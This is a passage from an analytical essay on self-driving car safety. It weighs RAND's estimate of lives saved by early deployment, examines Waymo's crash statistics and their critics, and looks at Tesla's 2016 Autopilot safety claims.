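A simplified version of the published example shows where the lives come from. Suppose human drivers alone would kill 40,000 people every year until 2070, and suppose the cars' safety and their share of miles both rise in straight lines between the dates in the example. Early release then saves 840,000 lives and waiting saves 432,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growing traffic, but the ratio between them is almost the same. Changing the dates gives other totals:

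| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 90 per cent safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2020, 90 per cent safer by 2040 | 821,000 |
| Release in 2020, never more than 10 per cent safer | 96,000 |
| Wait until 2040, 90 per cent safer at release | 432,000 |
| Wait until 2060, 90 per cent safer at release | 48,000 |

Almost nine-tenths of the lives that early release saves depend on the cars becoming much better after they go on sale. If the cars stayed 10 per cent safer than human drivers for fifty years, they would save fewer than 100,000 people, far fewer than waiting until 2040 for much better cars would save.

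The benefit of early release depends only partly on whether it causes the cars to improve. If the cars would have become 90 per cent safer by 2040 with or without customers, early release still saves 389,000 more lives than waiting. People replace their cars slowly, so an earlier release means that self-driving cars will be driving more miles by the time they are very safe. In RAND's own example, putting the cars on the road makes them nearly perfect only five years sooner.

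How long the wait would last depends heavily on the learning assumption. If engineers can't build a nearly perfect car without large fleets on public roads, a government that insists on one may wait until 2060 or for ever, and by 2070 it will have saved hardly anyone. But if engineers can reach 90 per cent by 2035 through testing alone, and the finished cars then spread in about 12 years instead of 30, waiting saves as many lives as early release. RAND acknowledges this possibility but calls such fast improvement without wide deployment implausible.

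The number of lives saved also depends on how safe ordinary cars become. If automatic braking and similar features made ordinary driving 30 per cent safer by 2050, a self-driving car 90 per cent safer than today's driver would save a third fewer lives per mile, and one only 10 per cent safer than today's driver would add to the death toll. Kalra had warned Congress about this sort of surprise. In 1977 NHTSA expected airbags to save about 9,000 lives a year, but they have saved 2,000 to 3,000, partly because far more people than expected started wearing seat belts.

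### Whether the cars need customers in order to improve

Kalra argues that self-driving cars can improve through deployment because a company can use one car's mistake to correct every car it runs, whereas usually only the driver who makes a mistake learns from it. The more miles the cars drive, and the more varied the roads and weather, the more mistakes there are to learn from. In her testimony, Kalra concluded that a rule requiring cars to be nearly perfect before release could prevent them from ever becoming so, because they would not get the experience they need.

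Kalra also raised the possibility that governments might allow cars *less* safe than the average driver if early use made them improve quickly enough. Cars that were 10 per cent more dangerous and drove 1 per cent of miles would kill about 40 extra people a year. If their early use meant that the cars began saving 28,800 lives a year one year sooner, the gain would seem to far outweigh those deaths. But the deaths would come first, and the gain would depend on a forecast about decades ahead. She acknowledged that the risk would fall on early customers and other road users, while the benefit would go to people who adopted the cars later.

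Supporters compare self-driving cars to teenage drivers. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that society tolerates teenagers' bad driving because there is no other way to turn them into safer adult drivers. Koopman finds the comparison less reassuring because teenagers are a small share of drivers, most of them improve within a few years, and more experienced drivers make allowances for them. If a fleet drove like an average 18-year-old and made up most of a city's traffic, the roads could be more dangerous for a long time. Kalra also uses the analogy, but she includes the minimum driving age and the restrictions on learners, so she can accept most of Koopman's points.

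A company can also learn by running its software in "shadow mode", in which a human drives and the software only records what it would have done. Engineers then look for cases where the two disagree. In her testimony Kalra said that shadow mode could test a system within weeks or months without exposing the public to undue risk, though nobody had yet validated it. The method requires a large fleet of ordinary cars, and it can't show how other road users would have reacted to the software's decisions.

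Simulation is the other main alternative. By 2017 developers were already driving millions of miles in simulators, but Kalra told Gizmodo that one would have to be "really optimistic" to expect to reach perfection that way. Small test fleets had improved more than this debate tends to suggest. Google's test cars went about 600 miles between handovers to a human driver in late 2014 and about 2,800 miles a year later. Kalra used the increase to show that experience helps, though she noted that the measure is a poor guide to safety because test drivers may take over for different reasons. But the improvement came from a small fleet with trained staff at the wheel, without any risk to customers.

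Later evidence also counts against the need for *widespread* deployment. The 68 per cent fall in crashes that the insurers' institute found for Waymo is close to RAND's 75 per cent threshold, although RAND's figure is for deaths. Waymo achieved this with a tiny share of American mileage, in cities it chose. Much of that driving was with paying passengers, so the company did learn from deployment, but at a scale that is almost negligible in RAND's model.

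Improvement does not always speed up after release, either. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, observes that fundamental advances in a safety technology tend to slow once it is on the road. Smaller corrections continue and can add up to a lot, as they did for airbags. Self-driving cars have an advantage here because a company can send new software to cars it has already built.

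### Proving that a car is 10 per cent safer

A rule that allows self-driving cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver requires someone to measure that difference. "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety," Kalra said in TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are slightly safer than human drivers. At the 2025 death rate, 10 billion miles of human driving would lead to about 110 deaths, and cars that were 10 per cent safer would reduce that to 99. But a count of around 100 commonly varies by 10 or so by chance, so a gap of 11 is weak evidence. Being reasonably confident of the difference would take more than 30 billion miles, over a hundred times Waymo's driverless total by June 2026. A 90 per cent advantage would show up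 far sooner, since it would mean about one death in one billion miles instead of 11. *Driving to Safety*, an earlier study by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not establish a car's safety before release.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 450 million miles of driving might be enough to detect a 10 per cent difference in the injury rate. A regulator would still have to infer the death rate from the injury rate.

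Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update, perhaps one a week, could make earlier mileage a poor guide to how the cars will drive next. This is a problem for the case for early release, which depends on the cars continually improving. A company could answer that a long run of updates with falling crash rates is good evidence about its development process, even if it proves little about the next version.

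In practice, a 10 per cent rule would rely on an engineering estimate. If that estimate could be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, the rule would sometimes admit cars that are 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, whereas a 30 per cent threshold would not. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a blog post, adds that somebody credible must recognise when the cars become safer than human drivers, and that other people must then believe it.

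### If the public turns against the cars

Kalra and Groves did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could stop the whole industry and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". Groves told TTNews that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. The full report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter, concludes that a middle ground "may prove to save the most lives overall".

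A halt of that length would reverse the main result. In the simplified example, suppose the cars go on sale in 2020 and a crash takes them off the road in 2025. They return in 2045, 90 per cent safer, and spread over 30 years. By 2070 they would have saved about 303,000 people, compared with 432,000 if their release had waited until 2040. Since early release saved more lives in all 500 of the long-term comparisons, the scenarios evidently did not include a halt like this. According to TTNews, they also left out terrorists hacking the cars.

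Even so, on these figures, the risk of backlash would justify waiting until 2040 only if the chance of a halt was above about 76 per cent. A short wait is much easier to defend. Moving every date in the early-release example back by five years would lead to 144,000 more deaths. If releasing the cars in 2020 carried a 27 per cent chance of a 20-year halt, and five more years of work removed that chance, the two policies would be expected to save the same number of lives. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* reports that commercial development slowed after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

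### Who made the estimate and how others used it

RAND disclosed that when Kalra did the research, her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and that he had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. It stated that neither he nor those companies had influenced the report. RAND paid for the work out of donations and its own income, and the report was peer reviewed.

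The connection is a good reason to examine the assumptions closely. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017) is an online tool that lets anyone change them and see the new death toll. It describes the forces involved as "deeply uncertain".

Critics objected to that uncertainty from the start. In *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017), Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety officials, called the analysis "deeply speculative" and said there was still no agreed way to compare the cars with human drivers. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, had argued a few months earlier that claims about lives saved assume machines are infallible. That objection doesn't apply to Kalra and Groves, who assumed the cars would go on killing people. The group had a stronger point when it warned of new dangers while human drivers and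 self-driving cars share the road, which they do for at least half a century in RAND's example.

Other writers took up the conclusion. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) describes how news outlets across the country picked up RAND's work, often together with Rosekind's remark about waiting for the perfect. Bailey and Erickson also quote an investor who wrote in Forbes that "studies" showed billions of miles of driving were needed to prove the cars safe, and that thousands of people would die in the meantime. They point out that the "studies" were one study by two RAND researchers. Sylvester and Raff were more careful in *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018). They wrote that delaying a life-saving innovation "is itself deadly", but they were objecting to delay over contrived moral dilemmas and insisted on thorough safety testing before release.

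### What happened instead

In RAND's example, early adopters were queuing to buy self-driving cars in 2020, but no such car was actually on sale that year. Companies instead released robotaxi fleets one city at a time, Waymo in the United States and Baidu in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). Scanlon and colleagues report that the most automated vehicles were still mainly in commercial fleets at the end of 2025.

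Adoption has been far slower than in the example. If self-driving cars' share of American miles had been rising in a straight line to 80 per cent by 2060, it would have been about 12 per cent in 2026. Regulators were not the only cause of the delay. Bailey and Erickson note that by 2019 Tesla, Uber and Daimler had dropped some of their self-driving programmes or postponed launch dates. A model that begins when the government gives permission can't show how much of a delay the government caused.

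The traffic forecast in the example also looks too pessimistic so far. It assumed that without self-driving cars, deaths would rise as travel grew. But slightly fewer people died in crashes in 2025 than in 2016, even though humans still do almost all the driving.

Releasing the cars city by city is closer to what Kalra had recommended to Congress than to either column of RAND's example. She proposed a lower safety threshold for small trials in controlled conditions and a higher one for general use, much as drug regulators demand more evidence before each larger trial. She also cited a precedent from the 1920s, when the government's Air Mail Service, which had a strict safety programme, suffered one death per 789,000 miles, while commercial flights suffered one per 13,500. The service's record helped persuade the airlines to ask for regulation.

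Waiting also sacrifices far fewer lives when a fleet is small. Suppose a city admits 500 robotaxis and each drives 50,000 miles a year. Human drivers covering the same 25 million miles would be involved in about one death every four years, so even a flawless fleet would prevent only about one death in that time. Holding the fleet at 500 for another year to study its crashes would therefore lead to very few additional deaths by itself. The large losses of life in RAND's estimates would occur only if that year also delayed the time when such cars drive a large share of the country's miles.

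## Waymo's crash record and whether the comparison is fair

Kalra and Groves had to make assumptions about how safe self-driving cars would be, but Waymo's fleet now provides some evidence. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, which the company calls rider-only miles. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. In its latest release, on 24 September 2026, Waymo reported 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury.

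Those two percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, while its cars had 183, or 841 fewer. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 and 3, or 55 fewer. A count of three could easily have been one or six by chance, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is very large even at the low end.

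Waymo also announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. This claim is too strong, because 841 is an estimate that assumes humans would otherwise have driven every mile Waymo's cars drove, including the miles they drove empty.

Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by type, which helps with the worry that self-driving cars might make cyclists or pedestrians worse off:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
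|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Crashes that injured cyclists fell by 86 per cent and those that injured pedestrians by 93 per cent, both slightly more than the total. So far, Waymo's cars have not made passengers safer by making cyclists less safe. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but a car that brakes for no good reason will cause more of these crashes. Waymo's totals include both kinds.

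### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates its human benchmark, the rate of crashes per mile for human drivers, from state police records of crashes and official traffic estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo's own cars have driven few miles.

It then weights the benchmark by where Waymo drives, because crash rates are generally higher in dense districts. Suppose Waymo drives 60 per cent of its miles downtown, where humans have six injury crashes per million miles, and 40 per cent in suburbs, where they have two. The benchmark is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, even if most human driving takes place in the suburbs. The actual benchmarks range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

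Waymo also corrects the benchmark for injury crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. The correction makes only a modest difference to the comparison. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 per cent below the benchmark instead of 82 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag went off.

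The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second figure is the fair one to compare with a Waymo that drives 100 miles and collides with somebody. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so using crashes per mile for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous relative to them as it is.

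The number of crashes Waymo reports to the government is a poor guide too. Companies have had to report very minor contact, and in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo leaves crashes in which nothing touched its car out of its comparison, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it would miss a crash that a Waymo provoked without being hit or hitting anything.

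Waymo's researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. Their first comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the current figure, which is based on 38 times as many miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. It found the largest reduction in intersection crashes between vehicles, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts. Peer reviewers can judge the method, but they don't normally audit a company's records.

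### Who supplies the data

In the Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) collected most of the objections to Waymo's figures. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that Waymo controls what it shares and that he hadn't seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis". Liu wanted the raw data and controlled experiments.

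*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply published in The Argument, pointed out that Waymo must report every serious crash to the government and that anyone can download the records. Its writer disclosed that their wife works at Google. Timothy Lee, of the newsletter Understanding AI, checks how Waymo classifies its crashes and has occasionally found errors. He agreed that an outside analysis would be more credible than Waymo's, but said nobody had done one.

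IIHS did one six months later. Its researchers took the crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent qualified, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving itself. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is close to the company's own figure.

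The institute's results varied more from city to city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because the size of Waymo's advantage there depends on which crashes one counts, and perhaps also on how one weights the city's districts.

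Even the institute had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven, because no rule requires companies to report it. This is a real gap, but Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to account for the whole reduction in injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes instead, which anyone can check without knowing the mileage. If intersection crashes fall faster than other crashes, they will make up a smaller share of those that remain. The mix is consistent with Waymo's results, although this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

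Insurance claims are another check that takes some account of fault, since a liability insurer pays mainly for harm its customer caused. The reinsurance company Swiss Re found that over 3.8 million miles Waymo's cars led to 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily injury claims 92 per cent lower. The studies use an insurer's data but are not fully independent, because Swiss Re worked with Waymo on them and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, co-wrote the earlier one.

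Crash reports also suggest that other people cause most of Waymo's serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes 12 serious crashes in which somebody ran into a moving Waymo, including four in which an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. Fault was mixed or unclear in four others, including one in which a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph. Much of this information comes from Waymo, so a reader can't always tell whether the car could have done more to avoid the crash.

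None of these checks provides much evidence about other companies. Joseph Young, a spokesman for the insurers' institute, told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions. Zipper's headline was about robotaxis in general, and his doubts about them as a group were well founded.

### Where the cars drive

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in The New York Times that Waymo's results resemble those of a drug trial that doctors stop early because withholding the drug would be unethical. Schneier quotes this argument in *AI vs. Human Drivers* and finds it compelling, but he also finds the opposite argument compelling, that deaths would have halted a drug trial. Doctors in a trial assign patients to the drug at random, whereas Waymo chose its cities and streets, so the benchmark has to account for that choice.

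Liu objects that Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on highways. This would be a strong objection if Waymo compared its cars with the national crash rate, but it compares them with people driving on the same kinds of streets in the same counties, and city streets have more crashes per mile than most roads. The objection does limit what anyone can conclude from the record, which is evidence about surface streets in five cities with little snow. Results could be quite different on freeways or in a Minnesota winter.

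The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo's researchers found that human crash rates are higher late at night. If a taxi fleet does more of its driving at night than private cars do, as seems likely, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

### Empty cars and new cars

About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, so there is no occupant to injure. Phil Koopman told Zipper that he would therefore expect robotaxis to do a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis. He assumes that a robotaxi carries one person half the time and is otherwise empty, for an average of 0.5 people. A taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger half the time, for an average of 1.5.

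Empty seats in Waymo's cars probably account for some of the reduction in injuries, but they can't account for much of it. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its cars. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists mostly injure people outside the car, and those fell by 88 per cent, from an expected 201 to 24. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle fell by 82 per cent, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

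Waymo's cars are also newer than the average American car and have better safety equipment. Swiss Re accounted for this by comparing them with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for bodily injury than those cars. Both reductions were only two percentage points smaller than in the comparison with all cars.

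### Remote staff and software updates

When a Waymo can't interpret something, it can request help from a person in a call centre. Zipper reports that some of these people work as far away as the Philippines and occasionally take the controls, while Waymo describes them as giving the car extra information. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its cars safe without disclosing the extent of this "human babysitting". Waymo replied that the German firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found it followed industry practice. The journalist Junko Yoshida says nobody outside the company seems to know how many cars each person looks after.

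The remote staff's role hardly matters for judging Waymo's past record, because the crash rate reflects the software and the staff together, and a cyclist is equally safe whichever of them stopped the car. It matters much more for predicting how a larger fleet would perform. If Waymo doubled its fleet without doubling its staff, or if every car needed help at once, the old crash rate might no longer apply. In December 2025, a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. Cummings thinks the remote staff may have contributed to the problem.

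Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major software update, because updates can make old mileage a poor guide to the current software's safety. Waymo answers that it tests every version before release, and that researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, as in studies of automatic braking across several manufacturers.

Waymo's successive releases show no sign that its safety record is getting worse. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent in its March 2026 release, in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) that June, and in September. These figures are running totals, which could hide a recent change, but subtracting June's figures from September's gives a rough result for the newest 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had about 30 injury crashes over those miles, against an expected 160, a reduction of around 80 per cent. Koopman is right, though,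 that an update can introduce a serious fault that doesn't show up in these totals, as happened when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses.

### The average driver

Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Critics say a self-driving car should have to be safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from the driving cities have now, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

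The right benchmark depends on who is making the comparison. A cyclist shares the road with drunk drivers as well as sober ones, so she should compare Waymo with the average driver. A careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo should compare it with her own driving. If she is half as likely as the average driver to be in an injury crash, Waymo's rate is still about 64 per cent lower than hers. To match it, she would have to be more than five times as safe as average, which would be difficult because so many crashes are someone else's fault.

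Professional drivers might be harder for Waymo to beat than average drivers. A report by Impact NYC concluded that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars but a significantly higher rate of crashes causing serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that finding, and it is hard to believe given Waymo's figures, which show three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one every 90 million. The Argument calculates that average American drivers are in a *fatal* crash about once every 56 million miles. If Waymo's figures are right, the finding could only be true if New York's hired drivers had serious or fatal crashes less often than average drivers have fatal ones alone. Impact NYC probably counted Waymo's crashes differently from Waymo.

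### Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. It includes them under "serious injury or worse". Victor conceded to Zipper that the company's cars had not driven enough miles for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

Zipper's article made the comparison anyway. By then Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one every 63.5 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths was the most accurate safety measure available. On that measure, Waymo's rate was 26 per cent higher than the average driver's. Bloomberg later corrected the American figure. According to The Argument, it was originally 123 million miles, which made Waymo look even worse.

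But two crashes are too few to support any conclusion. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count, is too wide. For rare, independent events, statisticians calculate it from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. If the true average for 127 million miles were 7.2 fatal crashes, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only 2.5 per cent, as would the chance of seeing two or more if the average were 0.24. Dividing both averages by the mileage gives an interval from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The American figure in the article is 1.25 deaths, so Waymo could have been six times as safe as human drivers or more than four times as dangerous.

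The comparison also mixed two units. Waymo's figure was the number of fatal crashes involving its cars, while the human figure was the number of deaths per mile. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, and each one counts as involved, so a fleet tends to look worse when measured by involvement than by deaths. The Argument corrects this by comparing Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo a third of a death for one crash and a seventh for the other, about 0.47 in all.

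| Method | Waymo, miles for each | Human drivers, miles for each | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fatal crashes against human deaths | 63.5 million | 80 million | 26 per cent higher |
| Fatal crashes on both sides | 63.5 million | 56 million | 12 per cent lower |
| Deaths on both sides, shared among vehicles | 270 million | 80 million | 70 per cent lower |

The last two methods are at least consistent, but they give very different answers from the same two crashes. The Argument doesn't claim that either proves Waymo safer. It objects that Zipper went from uncertainty about deaths to claiming that nobody knows whether a robotaxi is more likely to crash. That objection is justified, since crashes are common enough to count.

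None of these methods accounts for who caused the crash. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when a speeding driver hit the line of cars and killed someone in another vehicle. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider. The crash in Dallas, in which an SUV threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's lane, brought the total to three by August 2026.

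On 16 November 2026, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection and pushed it into another stopped Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that one person had life-threatening injuries; this was apparently the driver of the speeding car. Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a crash, whoever was at fault, so this collision could add two to the total for serious crashes, which stood at three in June.

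Three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, with an uncertainty interval of 0.2 to 3.2. This slightly overstates the rate because the mileage excludes Dallas and all driving since June. The interval is narrower than it was at half the distance, but it still extends well above and well below the human rate.

### From injuries to deaths

The Argument defends the usual inference that cars which hit fewer pedestrians, set off fewer airbags and cause fewer serious injuries very probably kill fewer people. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

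CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* warns against trusting small samples. The Gates Foundation once funded more small schools after noticing that many of the best schools were small, but small schools were also among the worst, because averages vary more in small groups. The warning applies to deaths, since human drivers would have had only about three over the miles Waymo has driven. It applies much less to serious crashes, because Waymo had 3 where human drivers would have had 58, a difference too large to be luck.

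Deaths may still have fallen by less than serious injuries. Liu suspects that people are less likely to wear seat belts in robotaxis, as in other hired cars, which would make a given crash more deadly, although Waymo requires its riders to wear them. The kinds of crash that remain may be a bigger problem, because a cautious car can avoid its own mistakes but not a speeding driver who hits it while it waits at a light, and speeding drivers cause especially deadly crashes.

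A 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes may not mean a 95 per cent reduction in deaths. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes are presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. At the national rate of one fatal crash every 56 million miles, human drivers would have been in nearly five over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's rate were 95 per cent lower, the chance of two or more fatal crashes over that distance would be only about one in forty. The national rate is a crude benchmark for city streets, so this is weak evidence that Waymo has reduced deaths by less than it has reduced serious crashes.

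### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would need to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The human rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would have this chance of driving *n* hundred million miles without a death:

probability of no deaths = e^(−1.09 × *n*)

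A fleet as deadly as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death (3.00 ÷ 1.09 = 2.75 hundred million, where 3.00 is −ln 0.05). Driving that far without one is therefore taken as enough to show that a fleet is less deadly than human drivers.

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it passed that distance in July 2026. Whether those miles were free of deaths depends on which deaths count. There is no evidence that a Waymo has caused a death, but if only deaths caused by a Waymo count, the human rate should also exclude deaths that no driver caused, such as that of a pedestrian who stepped in front of a car without warning. If drivers cause four-fifths of road deaths, the required distance rises to about 344 million miles. If every fatal crash counts, regardless of cause, Waymo has had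 three, and the same method requires about 711 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock thought test fleets would take decades to drive these distances. Waymo now covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but only because it runs a taxi service, so the evidence has come from exposing the public to the cars rather than from tests before release.

Showing that the cars are clearly safer takes more driving than showing that they are no worse, around 2 billion miles by Koopman's estimate. Human drivers would cause about 22 deaths over that distance at the 2025 rate. If Waymo's cars had half as many, 11, the confidence interval would run from 5.5 to 19.7. That excludes 22, so 2 billion miles would be enough to show that the cars were safer. Waymo would reach that distance in about 2034 at its present pace, or earlier if its fleet keeps growing. Koopman expects that nobody will know the net effect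 on safety at scale for years. If regulators followed his advice to restart the mileage count after every major software update, probably no single version would reach 2 billion miles, and they would have to keep judging the risk of death mainly from injuries.

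## Tesla's use of the argument for driver assistance

Waymo's director of safety research conceded that 127 million miles were too few to support conclusions about fatal crashes. In 2016, Tesla drew such a conclusion from 130 million miles about Autopilot, a system that still needed a driver. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

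On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Williston, Florida. The car did not brake, and its driver died. Scientific American's *What the First Driverless Car Fatality Means for Self-Driving Tech* called the crash the first known fatal accident involving a self-driving vehicle, although the car had only driver assistance.

### What Tesla and Musk claimed

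Tesla announced the death on 30 June in a blog post, which WRAL TechWire reprinted. The company said it was the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one death every 94 million miles in the United States. It said the data was "unequivocal" that Autopilot, with a driver overseeing it, produced "a statistically significant improvement in safety".

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further in an email to a Fortune writer. Loomis and Task (2016) quoted him as saying that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and that about half a million of them would have been saved if Autopilot had been "universally available". He told the writer to "do the bloody math". A week later, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Is Sticking With Autopilot* (Korosec, 2016) reported that Musk would educate customers about the system rather than disable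 it.

Musk made the moral argument later that month in Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux*. He wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability.

On a press call on 19 October, Musk applied the argument to journalists. He complained that they covered the few Autopilot crashes far more than the 1.2 million deaths a year in ordinary cars. If a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, he said, "you're killing people". The transcripts in Electrek and Inverse differ by a few words, but both include the accusation, as does the Associated Press report *Tesla CEO*.

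Gizmodo Australia objected that Musk assumed the cars were safer, which was the point in dispute. Musk also switched from discussing crashes involving Autopilot to discussing people giving up autonomous vehicles, which Tesla did not sell.

### One death in 130 million miles

One death in 130 million miles is a rate of 0.77 per 100 million miles. The American rate was 1.06, or one death every 94 million miles, so Autopilot's rate looked 28 per cent lower. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single death, calculated as for Waymo's fatal crashes, runs from about 0.02 to 4.3 per 100 million miles, so Autopilot could have been anywhere from 50 times as safe as the average driver to four times as dangerous. Even if it had been as dangerous as the average driver, there would have been about a 60 per cent chance of no more than one death over that distance.

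On the day of Tesla's announcement, CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) quoted someone who said the figures were "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement". Fortune (2016) accepted Tesla's description of the crash as a "statistical inevitability". This is true in the sense that any car, safe or dangerous, will eventually be in a fatal crash if people drive it far enough.

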